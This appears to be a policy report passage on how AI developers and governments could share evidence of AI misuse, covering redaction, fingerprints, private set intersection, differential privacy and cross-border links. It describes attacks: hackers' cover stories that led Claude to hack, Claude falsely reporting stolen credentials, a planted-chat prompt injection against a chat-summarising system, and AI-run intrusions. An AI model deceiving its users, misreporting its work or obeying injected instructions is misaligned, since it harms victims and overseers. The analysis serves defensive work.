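The November report paraphrases the hackers' cover story but doesn't quote their prompts. With the exact wording, another developer could have tested whether the story worked on its own models. Copycats could have used it too, so working prompts are safer shared with a closed group than in a public report. Anthropic has since published snippets of malicious code and prompts in its September 2026 report, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

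Full logs would have been most useful to the victims. A company could have learned which databases Claude had opened, which passwords it had taken and which of its reported successes were false, since Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. But the logs would also have contained some of what Claude stole. In one example in the report, it extracted account details and password hashes from a database and sorted the results by intelligence value. A government centre that collected the full logs could hold private data about the victims' staff and customers, most of whom had probably never dealt with the hackers or Claude.

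More text doesn't always make a threat clearer. The September report describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it. An analyst would have learned more from one paragraph about how the apps charged their users than from another thousand conversations.

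The right form of evidence depends on what the recipient needs to know, and few recipients would have needed every log from the GTG-1002 campaign. Reasoning traces, for example, might have shown whether Claude doubted the cover story. That would matter to anyone retraining the model, but it would be of little use to a bank trying to replace stolen passwords.

### Why removing names is not enough

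The usual way to make a log safer is redaction. Software replaces names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders, and a person checks the result. But the remaining context can still identify someone.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes a test on interviews with 125 scientists, from a set that Anthropic had published without names. In 24 of the interviews, the scientist mentioned at least one publication. An AI agent with web search found the publication in six of those 24 cases by matching details such as methods, results and timeline. Some of the publications it found were theses, which have only one author.

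Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a larger test in which they knew the right answers. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people and had AI models try to name each person. The five best set-ups succeeded 47 to 48 percent of the time. Wen and Li then masked named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in a sample of the interviews that models could identify. At least one model still identified 85.3 percent of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

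Most chatbot users would be harder to identify than the people in this test, who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, though they had no list of correct identities to check against and may have missed some. If the same rate held for chats, about 340 people would be identifiable from 10,000 redacted logs.

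A more careful method replaces revealing details with general ones. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), a model first identifies an interview's main topic so that later steps can preserve it. It then lists phrases, or combinations of phrases, that someone could search for online. "The only heart surgeon on the island" might become "a hospital doctor". This suits research interviews because the main topic survives, but it is less suitable for threat evidence because the searchable detail is often the useful part. Changing the address of a fake login page to "a website" would protect the hospital it imitates, but nobody could use the evidence to block the page.

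### Comparing lists without showing them

Sometimes a company only needs to know whether another company has seen the same text. It can find out with a hash function, which turns a text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly run the function backwards. A developer could send the fingerprint of a jailbreak to its competitors, who could compare it with fingerprints of the prompts they receive, without anyone sharing chats.

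Sharing fingerprints of text works when attackers reuse the same wording. Anthropic's September report describes a campaign by Alibaba to copy Claude's reasoning, which reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The campaign inserted a fixed prompt into each request, so a fingerprint of that prompt could have matched many of those requests. But changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and GTG-1002 could have had an AI model reword its cover story for every session. Fingerprints based on meaning can catch rewording, but they also match innocent texts on the same subject, and researchers have recovered much of the original text from some of these fingerprints.

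Ordinary fingerprints are a poor way to hide account details. A company that receives a list of hashed email addresses can hash every address it knows and look for matches. Private set intersection prevents this by adding secret keys. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI want to find the email addresses that both have flagged:

1. Each company turns every flagged address x into a number, H(x), using the same public function.
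2. Anthropic raises its numbers to a secret power a, and OpenAI raises its numbers to a secret power b. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result.
3. They swap lists, and each company applies its own secret power to the other's numbers.
4. They compare the two final lists. An address that both had flagged gives the same number on each, because (H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a. The other numbers look random.

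The overlap can be much more reliable than either list. Suppose the companies have a million customers in common, 50 of whom are attackers. Each company's filter catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Each list contains 45 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the overlap contains about 40 attackers and only one innocent person.

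Real filters would do worse, because both companies' filters might well flag the same novelist or security teacher. The method also misses anyone who uses a different email address with each company. Anthropic's September report describes networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts, some with disposable addresses. Attackers with stolen keys would cause innocent customers to match. A dishonest company could submit its entire customer list to learn which of them the other had flagged, so the two companies would need an auditor to check that each list contained only flagged accounts.

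### Summaries of many chats

Developers can also have AI models summarise thousands of chats so that nobody has to read them all. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, explain how Anthropic's system, which the company used to call Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights, does this:

1. A small model writes a short description of each chat and leaves out personal details.
2. The software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with few chats or users. Fewer than 50 chats is one possible cut-off.
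3. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades the summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or higher passes.

The researchers found a way to get private information through all four steps. In their scenario, an attacker knows a user's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the user's disease. The attacker submits many copies of a fake chat with the same details, so the software groups them with the user's real chat. The copies also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the disease. The attacker submits one fewer copy than the minimum group size, so the software keeps the group only if it includes the real chat.

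The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65 percent of the target chats, and its confident answers were almost always right. The researchers used artificial medical chats and attacked their own copy of Clio, not the live system. The attack worked on fewer targets when the system analysed more chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it opened the system to some outside researchers and reported that a third-party audit had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit hadn't considered that an outside researcher, or someone they knew, could plant chats before a study. Their objection seems fair, but an attacker might have to plant a great many chats to reach one person in a system as large as Claude.

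The style of a summary also affects privacy. *CanaryBench* (2026) describes a test on 3,000 conversations in which summaries that quoted representative passages leaked private text. Keyword summaries offered a way to avoid this, but they would lose the wording that another developer might want to test.

A worse problem for threat sharing is that the summaries may leave out the threat. Software would probably group GTG-1002's small, harmless-looking tasks with genuine security testing. A new attack by one person might form its own group, but the system would discard that group for being too small.

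### Why does privacy noise hide rare threats?

*Urania* (2025) describes a way to summarise chats with differential privacy. This mathematical guarantee limits how much anyone can learn from the results about whether a particular person's data was included.

Suppose a centre wants to publish how many users asked about a certain attack. It adds a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, in which numbers closer to zero are more likely. If one user can change the count by at most 1, this noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε, where ε (epsilon) is a privacy setting. Any published result is then at most e^ε times as likely with a given user in the data as without. If ε is 0.5, that ratio is about 1.65, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8.

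| True count | Typical error | Error as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.8 | 0.09 percent |
| 3 | 2.8 | 94 percent |

A true count of 3,000 will come out between 2,994 and 3,006 about 95 percent of the time, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. But a true count of 3 has an 11 percent chance of coming out at zero or below. A true count of zero is just as likely to come out at 3 or above, so if the centre tracked 1,000 attack methods that nobody was using, about 112 of them would appear to have at least three users.

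Publishing the same count every week with fresh noise wouldn't fix this, because after a year anyone could average the 52 figures and reduce the typical error to 0.4. That would reveal the true count and undo most of the protection. A larger ε would make small counts more accurate but protect each user less. The method is designed to hide whether any one person is in the data, and a new threat may begin with one person. Noisy counts are therefore useful for tracking common scams but can't replace a written description of a rare attack.

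### Bringing the analyst to the data

The developer could also keep the logs and let an outside analyst inspect them on site. The analyst would work in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, and take away only notes that the developer had checked for private details. An analyst on site could also ask the developer to rerun the model, which can't be done from a reasoning trace alone.

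A secure server can do something similar without anyone travelling. The developer loads encrypted logs onto a chip that hides its working memory even from the people who run the server. The chip sends the developer a signed fingerprint of the program it is about to run. The developer checks that this is the agreed program before releasing the key to the logs. The program then searches the logs and sends out only the approved answer, such as "yes, this address appears in four accounts".

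*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. They ranked better information and incident sharing second in importance, and computing inside protected hardware fourth. The hardware proposal was about protecting models, code and data in general, so it offers only indirect support for using such hardware to share threat information.

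Neither arrangement makes private data completely safe. An analyst can remember what was on the screen, and showing a chat to an official may legally count as disclosing it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected chips. An analyst could also identify someone through a series of harmless-looking questions, such as how many flagged users live in a town, how many of those are nurses, and how many of those nurses asked about insulin. The developer should therefore record every question and limit how many each analyst may ask. The developer also chooses which logs to load, so even a perfect search would miss anything it left out.

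### What organisations already do

CISA's AI playbook relies mainly on labels and checklists. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) says that the guidance is for AI providers, developers and adopters, and that its sharing categories are also useful outside the agency's collaborative. These categories include malicious activity against AI systems, suspicious behaviour, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. The checklists show a company which details analysts need, which helps when its staff are writing a report during an attack.

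The company then chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label, which sets who may read the report. Red is the strictest. Below it, a stricter version of amber keeps the report inside the recipients' organisation, ordinary amber lets them pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, and green lets them share it with the wider security community. Clear is the least strict. Anthropic could have marked a general description of GTG-1002 green and the details of one victim red. But the labels are a convention with no legal force, and they don't limit what readers may do with the information.

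The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which members signed in March 2025, lets them use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. A company could use a competitor's jailbreak to improve its own safeguards, for instance, but not to make its model better at selling advertisements. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

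Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says the exchange has improved members' security but doesn't say how many reports they shared or how quickly. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring an arrangement with governments. Another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

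Companies already adjust what they share to suit the recipient. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published domain names and a server address. It privately told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their review systems, and told other AI developers how the scammers had used their models. Anthropic gave each recipient something it could act on without sharing millions of private conversations.

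### A two-stage procedure

A threat-sharing body could require this practice. Within a day of confirming an attack, the developer would send indicators and a short description, say which parts were still uncertain, and list the records it held. It would keep those records for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, but not send them yet.

A recipient that needed more would then submit a written request stating its question, why the description couldn't answer it, who would read the records and when it would delete them. A reviewer from outside the investigation would approve the least revealing form of the evidence that could answer the question. In the GTG-1002 case, a chemical company could have asked which of its databases Claude had opened and received only the parts of the logs about its own network. Government specialists who wanted to know whether Claude had doubted the cover story could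 have read the reasoning traces at Anthropic's office. Privacy law would still apply, so an official might need a warrant as well as the reviewer's approval.

Delay is the most obvious objection. The September report describes a criminal who attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, using similar techniques each time. If the attacks came at a steady pace, a warning 24 hours after the first would have reached about 22 of the companies in time, and a warning after 48 hours about 15. A request that took a week to approve would have helped none of them. Indicators and descriptions should therefore never wait for the second stage. The reviewer could also approve some narrow questions in advance, such as whether a certain address appears in a developer's records. Even then, a day is too long for some victims, since another attacker in the report went from one stolen access token to full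 control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Speed also has a drawback, because early descriptions are often wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines for formal incident reports can make the reports unreliable if the deadlines are set as though the company has already found the cause. The first description should therefore be easy to correct, and a correction alone should not lead to a penalty.

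The developer's control over the first description of an attack is harder to deal with. Nobody can ask for the records of an attack that the company hasn't mentioned, and a company may unintentionally describe its own failures too kindly, as Anthropic did when it first explained the Mythos 5 break-ins. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar weakness by scoring 16 companies on their promises to the government, which included sharing information about risks. The average score was 53 percent, and the Forum's six members had the six highest scores. Nobody had set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. The scores used only public evidence up to the end of 2024, so they may have missed confidential sharing.

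Random checks would make selective reporting riskier. Suppose a developer closes 200 misuse cases in a year and leaves something important out of its descriptions of 20 of them. An auditor who picked 20 cases at random and compared the descriptions with the full records in a secure room would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one incomplete description, and no logs would leave the building. These checks wouldn't uncover attacks the developer had never noticed, so the body would also need reports from victims and other companies.

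## What can one country's body not see, and can links abroad fill the gaps?

A national body would need reports from many victims and companies in other countries. Suppose an attacker downloads an open-weight model made in Beijing, runs it on a rented server in Frankfurt and breaks into a cloud company in Osaka. The attacker also copies customer records that the company stores for a retailer in Ohio. The model's developer sees nothing, because the attacker is using a private copy. The data centre in Frankfurt has a name for whoever rented the server, but it may be false. The company in Osaka finds the intrusion and reports it to a regulator in Tokyo. A US threat-sharing body might first hear of the attack from the retailer, long after a warning would have been useful.

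### Four blind spots

Foreign developers keep the chat logs of the models they host. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai run their own online services, and a US body can't expect them to report a suspicious user. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* linked DeepSeek's products to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. US officials can still test these models, but a test can't reveal who is using one in an attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

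Privately run open-weight models are harder still to watch. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor chats, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, and that users can remove the safeguards and share copies. The White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but reportedly not open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

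When attackers or victims are abroad, a national body can see only part of an attack, even if an American company hosts the model. The developer may have the log of an attack on a Japanese company, but only the victim knows what the attacker damaged. Attackers also reuse their methods, so a break-in in Tokyo may be the earliest sign of a similar one in Texas.

Foreign law can stop evidence from leaving a country even when its owner wants to share it. European privacy law restricts exports of personal data. Chinese rules that took effect in 2021 forbid companies from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

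Illegal resellers of access to closed models blur these categories. A reseller opens or steals accounts with an American developer and sells access to people who would rather not sign up themselves. The developer can read the prompts but can trace the account only to the reseller, and a single account may mix requests from dozens of customers.

### How much misuse could a national body see?

The share of misuse that a national body learns about from developers is the product of three numbers: the share that runs on models hosted by domestic developers, the share of that misuse the developers detect, and the share of detected cases they report. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of misuse by type of model, so the figures below are assumptions.

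| Situation | Runs on domestic hosted models | Detected | Reported | Seen by the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Perfect detection | 60% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Perfect detection and reporting | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Some attackers leave for other models | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

At the starting point, the body sees 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Better filters and stronger legal protection could raise that to at most 60 percent, because the other 40 percent never passes through a domestic developer's systems.

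The 60 percent isn't fixed either, because attackers can respond to monitoring. If developers raised detection from 50 to 80 percent, the share of misuse the body sees would rise from 15 to 24 percent. But if the tighter monitoring also drove away a third of the misuse on their models, the hosted share would fall to 40 percent and the body would see only 16 percent. The monitoring would still be somewhat useful, because it would deny those attackers the developers' best models.

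Links to other governments can extend what the US body sees only where someone abroad holds the evidence. Suppose the missing 40 percent consists of 15 percent on models hosted by foreign developers and 25 percent on privately run open-weight models. If foreign developers also detect half and report half of that to their own governments, and those governments pass on half of what they receive, the US body gains about 2 percentage points. Even if every developer and government did its part perfectly, the body would see only 75 percent, because no developer has logs from the privately run models.

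### How long until open-weight models catch up?

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives a threat-sharing body time to warn defenders. If developers report a new kind of attack on closed models, defenders can prepare before open-weight models catch up and similar attacks happen where no developer will see them.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about three to seven months, partly because they measure different things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November. The gap grows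 by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so a single figure can mislead.

The gap seems to be wider in hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the gap in overall ability had averaged four months since January 2026, but in October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap on Epoch's index of cyber skills. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with a model almost seven months older.

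An attacker may accept an older model because it is cheap. A full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who asked again when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

AISI cautioned against using these results to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in April. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. The testers had given it access to a deliberately vulnerable network. AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-protected bank. But a small company with nobody watching its network might not hold up much better than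 the simulated one.

### What Britain and Japan saw in autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency largely blamed freely available hacking frameworks, used with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks, which security testers built for legitimate exercises, let an AI model plan and run an attack. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

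The NCSC didn't say how many attacks there were, or how many used open models and how many used resold access. The difference matters because developers might catch resellers but can't see private copies of open models. Still, the agency learned of the trend at least partly from incident reports from organisations in several sectors, so its evidence didn't depend on a developer noticing anything.

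Japan has much better numbers because companies there must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The Personal Information Protection Commission published monthly counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in personal data leaks through unauthorised access", 2026). The commission received 303 reports in September, about 10 a day, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day.

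Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that attackers are thought to have used AI in many of these breaches, but the reports don't establish how many. The count sometimes overstates the number of separate attacks, because when one company stores data for another, both may report the same event, and a single attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers. But the figures also leave out breaches that banks and telecoms companies report through other ministries. Double counting could explain some of a fivefold rise, but probably not all of it.

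A US body that received the Japanese figures in mid-October would have known that something had changed, but not what. To find out, the two countries would have had to work together to get technical details from the victims, such as the addresses the attacks came from, and search American developers' logs for the same addresses.

### Five links between governments

Governments already have several ways to share information about AI, but most documented uses involve tests and general warnings rather than live attacks.

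| Link | What may pass | What blocks it | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes | Test results and methods | Company secrets, slow political approval | Yes, for tests in 2024 and 2026 |
| International network of AI institutes | Testing methods, standards, definitions | Fear of leaks, uneven security | Yes, for methods |
| Five Eyes | Classified intelligence, joint public alerts | Clearances, originator's consent, export controls | Yes, for a public AI alert in June 2026 |
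| EU serious-incident reports | Developers' accounts of harm | Confidentiality rules, fear of the regulator | No public sign of reports reaching the US |
| US–China incident channel | Notices about dangerous incidents | Distrust, secrecy, unclear responsibilities | No public sign of use |

The link between the American and British institutes has the best record. They signed a memorandum in 2024, and the British institute then shared its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American one (Pistillo and Stix, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, 2024). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows they can also work together on a Chinese model. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, and its weights were due by July 27, so the institutes had little time.

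A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that the joint test showed allies could publish results within days. By contrast, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's political leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. A better agreement with Britain wouldn't have prevented that delay. Neither test shows that the institutes can warn each other about a particular attacker, which they weren't set up to do.

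The international network of AI institutes includes more countries, but their cooperation is less deep. Just Security says that the United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods through it. Common methods let a Japanese institute repeat a British test and compare the results, but they give no immediate help to a hospital under attack.

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have exchanged secret intelligence for decades. In June 2026 they jointly warned that AI would transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The warning was too general to help anyone block an attack. Their classified exchanges are presumably more specific, but outsiders can't check this, and the companies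 that run most hospitals and power grids can't read them. Cuts aimed at CISA's foreign liaison staff have also weakened an obvious route for unclassified warnings.

Only the EU in this group makes reporting a legal duty. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that many developers have signed allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty also applies to foreign developers that offer such models in the EU, so the AI Office could learn about an incident at a Chinese company before any American agency does. But a serious incident generally means actual harm, so a new jailbreak that nobody has used wouldn't count. Developers also can't report what people do with private copies of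 their models unless somebody tells them.

Sending those reports on to Washington would be difficult. The Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. An AI-ISAC wouldn't be a regulator, and neither is CAISI, so it is unclear whether either would qualify. The AI Office's power to investigate companies may also make companies cautious about what they report. Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the staff who receive safety information from those who enforce the law. This separation would probably reassure companies more if the law required it, since officials could drop an internal policy after a scandal.

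The channel with China is the newest link and the hardest to judge. In September 2026 the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned in July that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. The two governments have struggled with this before. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings.

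The channel seems unsuited to routine threat reports. US officials would be very unlikely to send China the details of a case like the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. They could more plausibly use the channel to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's test model escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, US officials could quickly tell China that their government hadn't ordered the attack. China might not believe them, but would have more reason to if their earlier messages about smaller incidents had proved accurate.

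### What stops a warning at the border?

Intelligence services usually let the originator of a piece of information control where it goes next. The EU's agreement with Britain on classified information, for example, forbids either side from disclosing the other's material without prior written approval. This rule encourages governments to share because it reassures them that a third country won't expose their sources, but it also slows warnings. If Britain gave a US body classified details of an attack on a British hospital, the body would need Britain's approval before it could warn a hospital in Ohio.

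Each approval takes time that defenders may not have. Swire, in *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, cites an estimate that a working attack now appears on average 20 hours after someone discovers a flaw. Suppose a warning has to pass from an American developer to a US body, then to a British agency and finally to a British hospital. If each transfer takes six hours to approve, the hospital hears after 18 hours and has two hours left to act.

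Citizenship adds another limit. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) predicts that security clearances for company staff will stay scarce and restricted to US citizens. Frontier developers employ many foreigners, so the best person to interpret a strange attack on a model may be unable to read the intelligence about it. Export controls can also keep foreign staff from seeing unclassified details about weapons.

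Governments have a partial solution called a tear line. The agency that writes a secret report adds a version that leaves out how it got the information but keeps what recipients need to act. The secret version might explain that a spy supplied the address of a malicious server, while the tear-line version gives only the address. Pistillo and Stix add that US agencies already mark documents with the countries that may receive them, and suggest a similar marking for AI institutes. Both methods work best when the originator prepares the shareable version at the start, because a recipient who has to ask for one later must again wait for approval.

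Privacy law can stop a warning that contains no secrets at all. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data includes anything that relates to an identifiable person, and an internet address can qualify. A hospital in Munich that wanted to send a US agency its records of an AI-run attack would need a legal basis both for sharing the personal data and for sending it outside the EU. The second requirement is harder to meet:

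- The EU–US Data Privacy Framework permits transfers to American companies that have signed up, but government agencies can't join it.
- Two public authorities can sign a binding agreement with privacy safeguards, but that takes time, and the hospital would probably have to report to a German authority first.
- An exception for important reasons of public interest might cover an emergency, but European regulators interpret it narrowly, so it is a poor basis for a daily automatic feed.

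A company that gets this wrong can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so its lawyers may block more than the law requires. The fingerprint of a malicious file and a general description of the attacker's method usually aren't personal data, so the hospital could normally send both. The GDPR is a much greater obstacle to sharing full logs.

Swire proposes that regulators create a safe harbour for cybersecurity data or exempt it from limits on transfers. An exemption for threat indicators seems reasonable, because defenders need them quickly and they expose few people. Exempting everything useful for cybersecurity would go too far for chat logs, since almost any private conversation could help somebody judge a suspect's intent. Europeans would also want to know what American agencies could do with the data, and the 2015 sharing law lets those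 agencies use indicators in some prosecutions. The head of Australia's cyber agency said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge* that the country has legislated to ensure that information from industry is used only for security purposes. A US body that accepted the same limit for foreign reports would probably receive more of them.

US law, through the Stored Communications Act, also generally prevents American developers from giving users' chats to foreign agencies. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British investigators can order American companies to produce such records in serious criminal cases, but orders aimed at known suspects don't help investigators detect campaigns they are unaware of.

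### What should the British and American institutes share?

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to decide what the two institutes should share with the wider international network. Officials would first ask whether the information contains a company's secrets, then whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institutes would share it by default. If either is clearly yes, they would keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide anything in between case by case.

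By this test, the institutes would freely share testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident. They would decide individually whether to share early research, detailed testing methods and test results for released models. They would hold back test results for unreleased models, access to those models, and reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers.

Thurnherr worries most that companies will stop cooperating. AI institutes mostly depend on developers to volunteer information, and a developer that saw details of its unreleased model in a foreign newspaper might tell its own government less next time. A leaked incident report could also show thieves how to steal a model's weights.

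The caution is sensible, but it means the network wouldn't receive the evidence a threat-sharing body most wants. Thurnherr notes that the institutes could share less detailed reports instead. After an attack on a developer, for instance, the British institute might get the full technical account, while the rest of the network got the attacker's method and a list of files to look for.

Shared definitions may also be more useful than they seem, because current national reports can't be combined to tell whether AI-run attacks are rising worldwide. Japan counts breaches of personal data, the EU counts serious harm, and the NCSC describes a trend without numbers. If ten governments agreed on one short form to record when an attack began, how the attacker got in and why the victim suspected AI, they could compare their results without exchanging secrets.

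Pistillo and Stix want institutes to share more, alerting one another as soon as a model shows an early sign of a dangerous capability, provided the recipient can keep the information secure. They argue that governments already exchange sensitive information about banks, nuclear plants and disease across borders every day. This is good evidence that secure exchange is possible. But a nuclear regulator can compel a power company to report, so a leak doesn't cut off its supply of information. An AI institute that relies on goodwill could lose its supply after a leak, so its government would need to make some reports mandatory for the comparison to hold.

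Hersman considers a fully joint international body too complex and slow to negotiate, and thinks a network of linked national bodies is more feasible. The obstacles described above support that view. A joint body would have to settle whose privacy law applied, whose clearances counted and which courts could demand its files. Linked bodies can each follow their own law and start by sharing whatever they are already allowed to send.

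Links abroad can be slow to set up and use. If ten countries each wanted a separate agreement with every other, they would need 45. A warning may also have to pass through two national offices before it reaches anyone who can use it. A common template would save much of the negotiation, and the countries could agree in advance to share threat indicators without further approval, keeping the slower checks for logs and intelligence. Such a network would serve its richest members best. Hersman notes that a wide gap in knowledge already separates the United States and Britain from most other states, and expects it to grow because foreigners have limited access to frontier models.

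### Evidence that developers don't have

None of these links covers privately run models, because governments can't exchange logs that none of them has. The attacker may have kept a log, but investigators would have to find and seize the computer. Restricting future releases wouldn't recall the copies already downloaded. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to their most capable models, while the US government considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. A limit on law-abiding companies would do little to stop a criminal and could hurt defenders. The Next Web reported, for example, that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in.

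Victims can report an attack whatever model the attacker used. In the earlier calculation, the US body saw 15 percent of misuse through domestic developers. If victims also noticed and reported one case in five, independently of what developers saw, the total would rise to 32 percent. Perfect sharing by foreign governments would raise the 15 percent only to about 19, because foreign developers would still miss or fail to report most cases. These figures depend on the assumed rates, and some misuse, such as research into a toxin, has no victim to report it until the toxin is used. But the comparison suggests that a government with limited money should make reporting easy for its own hospitals and companies before it spends years negotiating with other countries.

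A victim usually can't tell which model the attacker used, or even whether AI was involved. The report form should therefore ask for things a victim can observe, such as how quickly one action followed another and which tools the attacker left behind. The NCSC says current frameworks are easy to detect because they search exhaustively, but it warned that future ones might be built for stealth. Decoy servers could also help, because they can contain a hidden line of text instructing any AI agent that reads it to send a particular reply, which a human intruder would be unlikely to do.

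Companies that run the internet's infrastructure hold other pieces of the evidence. The largest open-weight models need hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, so many attackers will have to rent computers. The provider can't normally read what the model writes, but it knows who paid and can see a rented machine contacting thousands of unrelated networks. In the Frankfurt example, with both the data centre's records and the intrusion report from Osaka, police would have a payment to trace and the retailer in Ohio would know which address to search for. An attacker who ran a smaller model on a home computer, or used stolen computing power, would leave no such record.

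For many defenders, the missing information matters less than it seems. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. A hospital can close an old flaw or block a malicious address without knowing which model the attacker used. Developers and officials need more information, because they have to judge which safeguards are failing and whether a new open-weight model has made attacks worse. To answer those questions, a national body would have to combine victims' reports with test results and admit that its answers are estimates.

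## Would a different kind of institution avoid these obstacles?

All four obstacles arise when a government agency collects voluntary reports about AI threats. Other designs would change who receives the reports or whether companies may refuse to send them. Two good test cases for these designs are the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a company test, and the espionage campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which hackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations.

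### Existing ISACs

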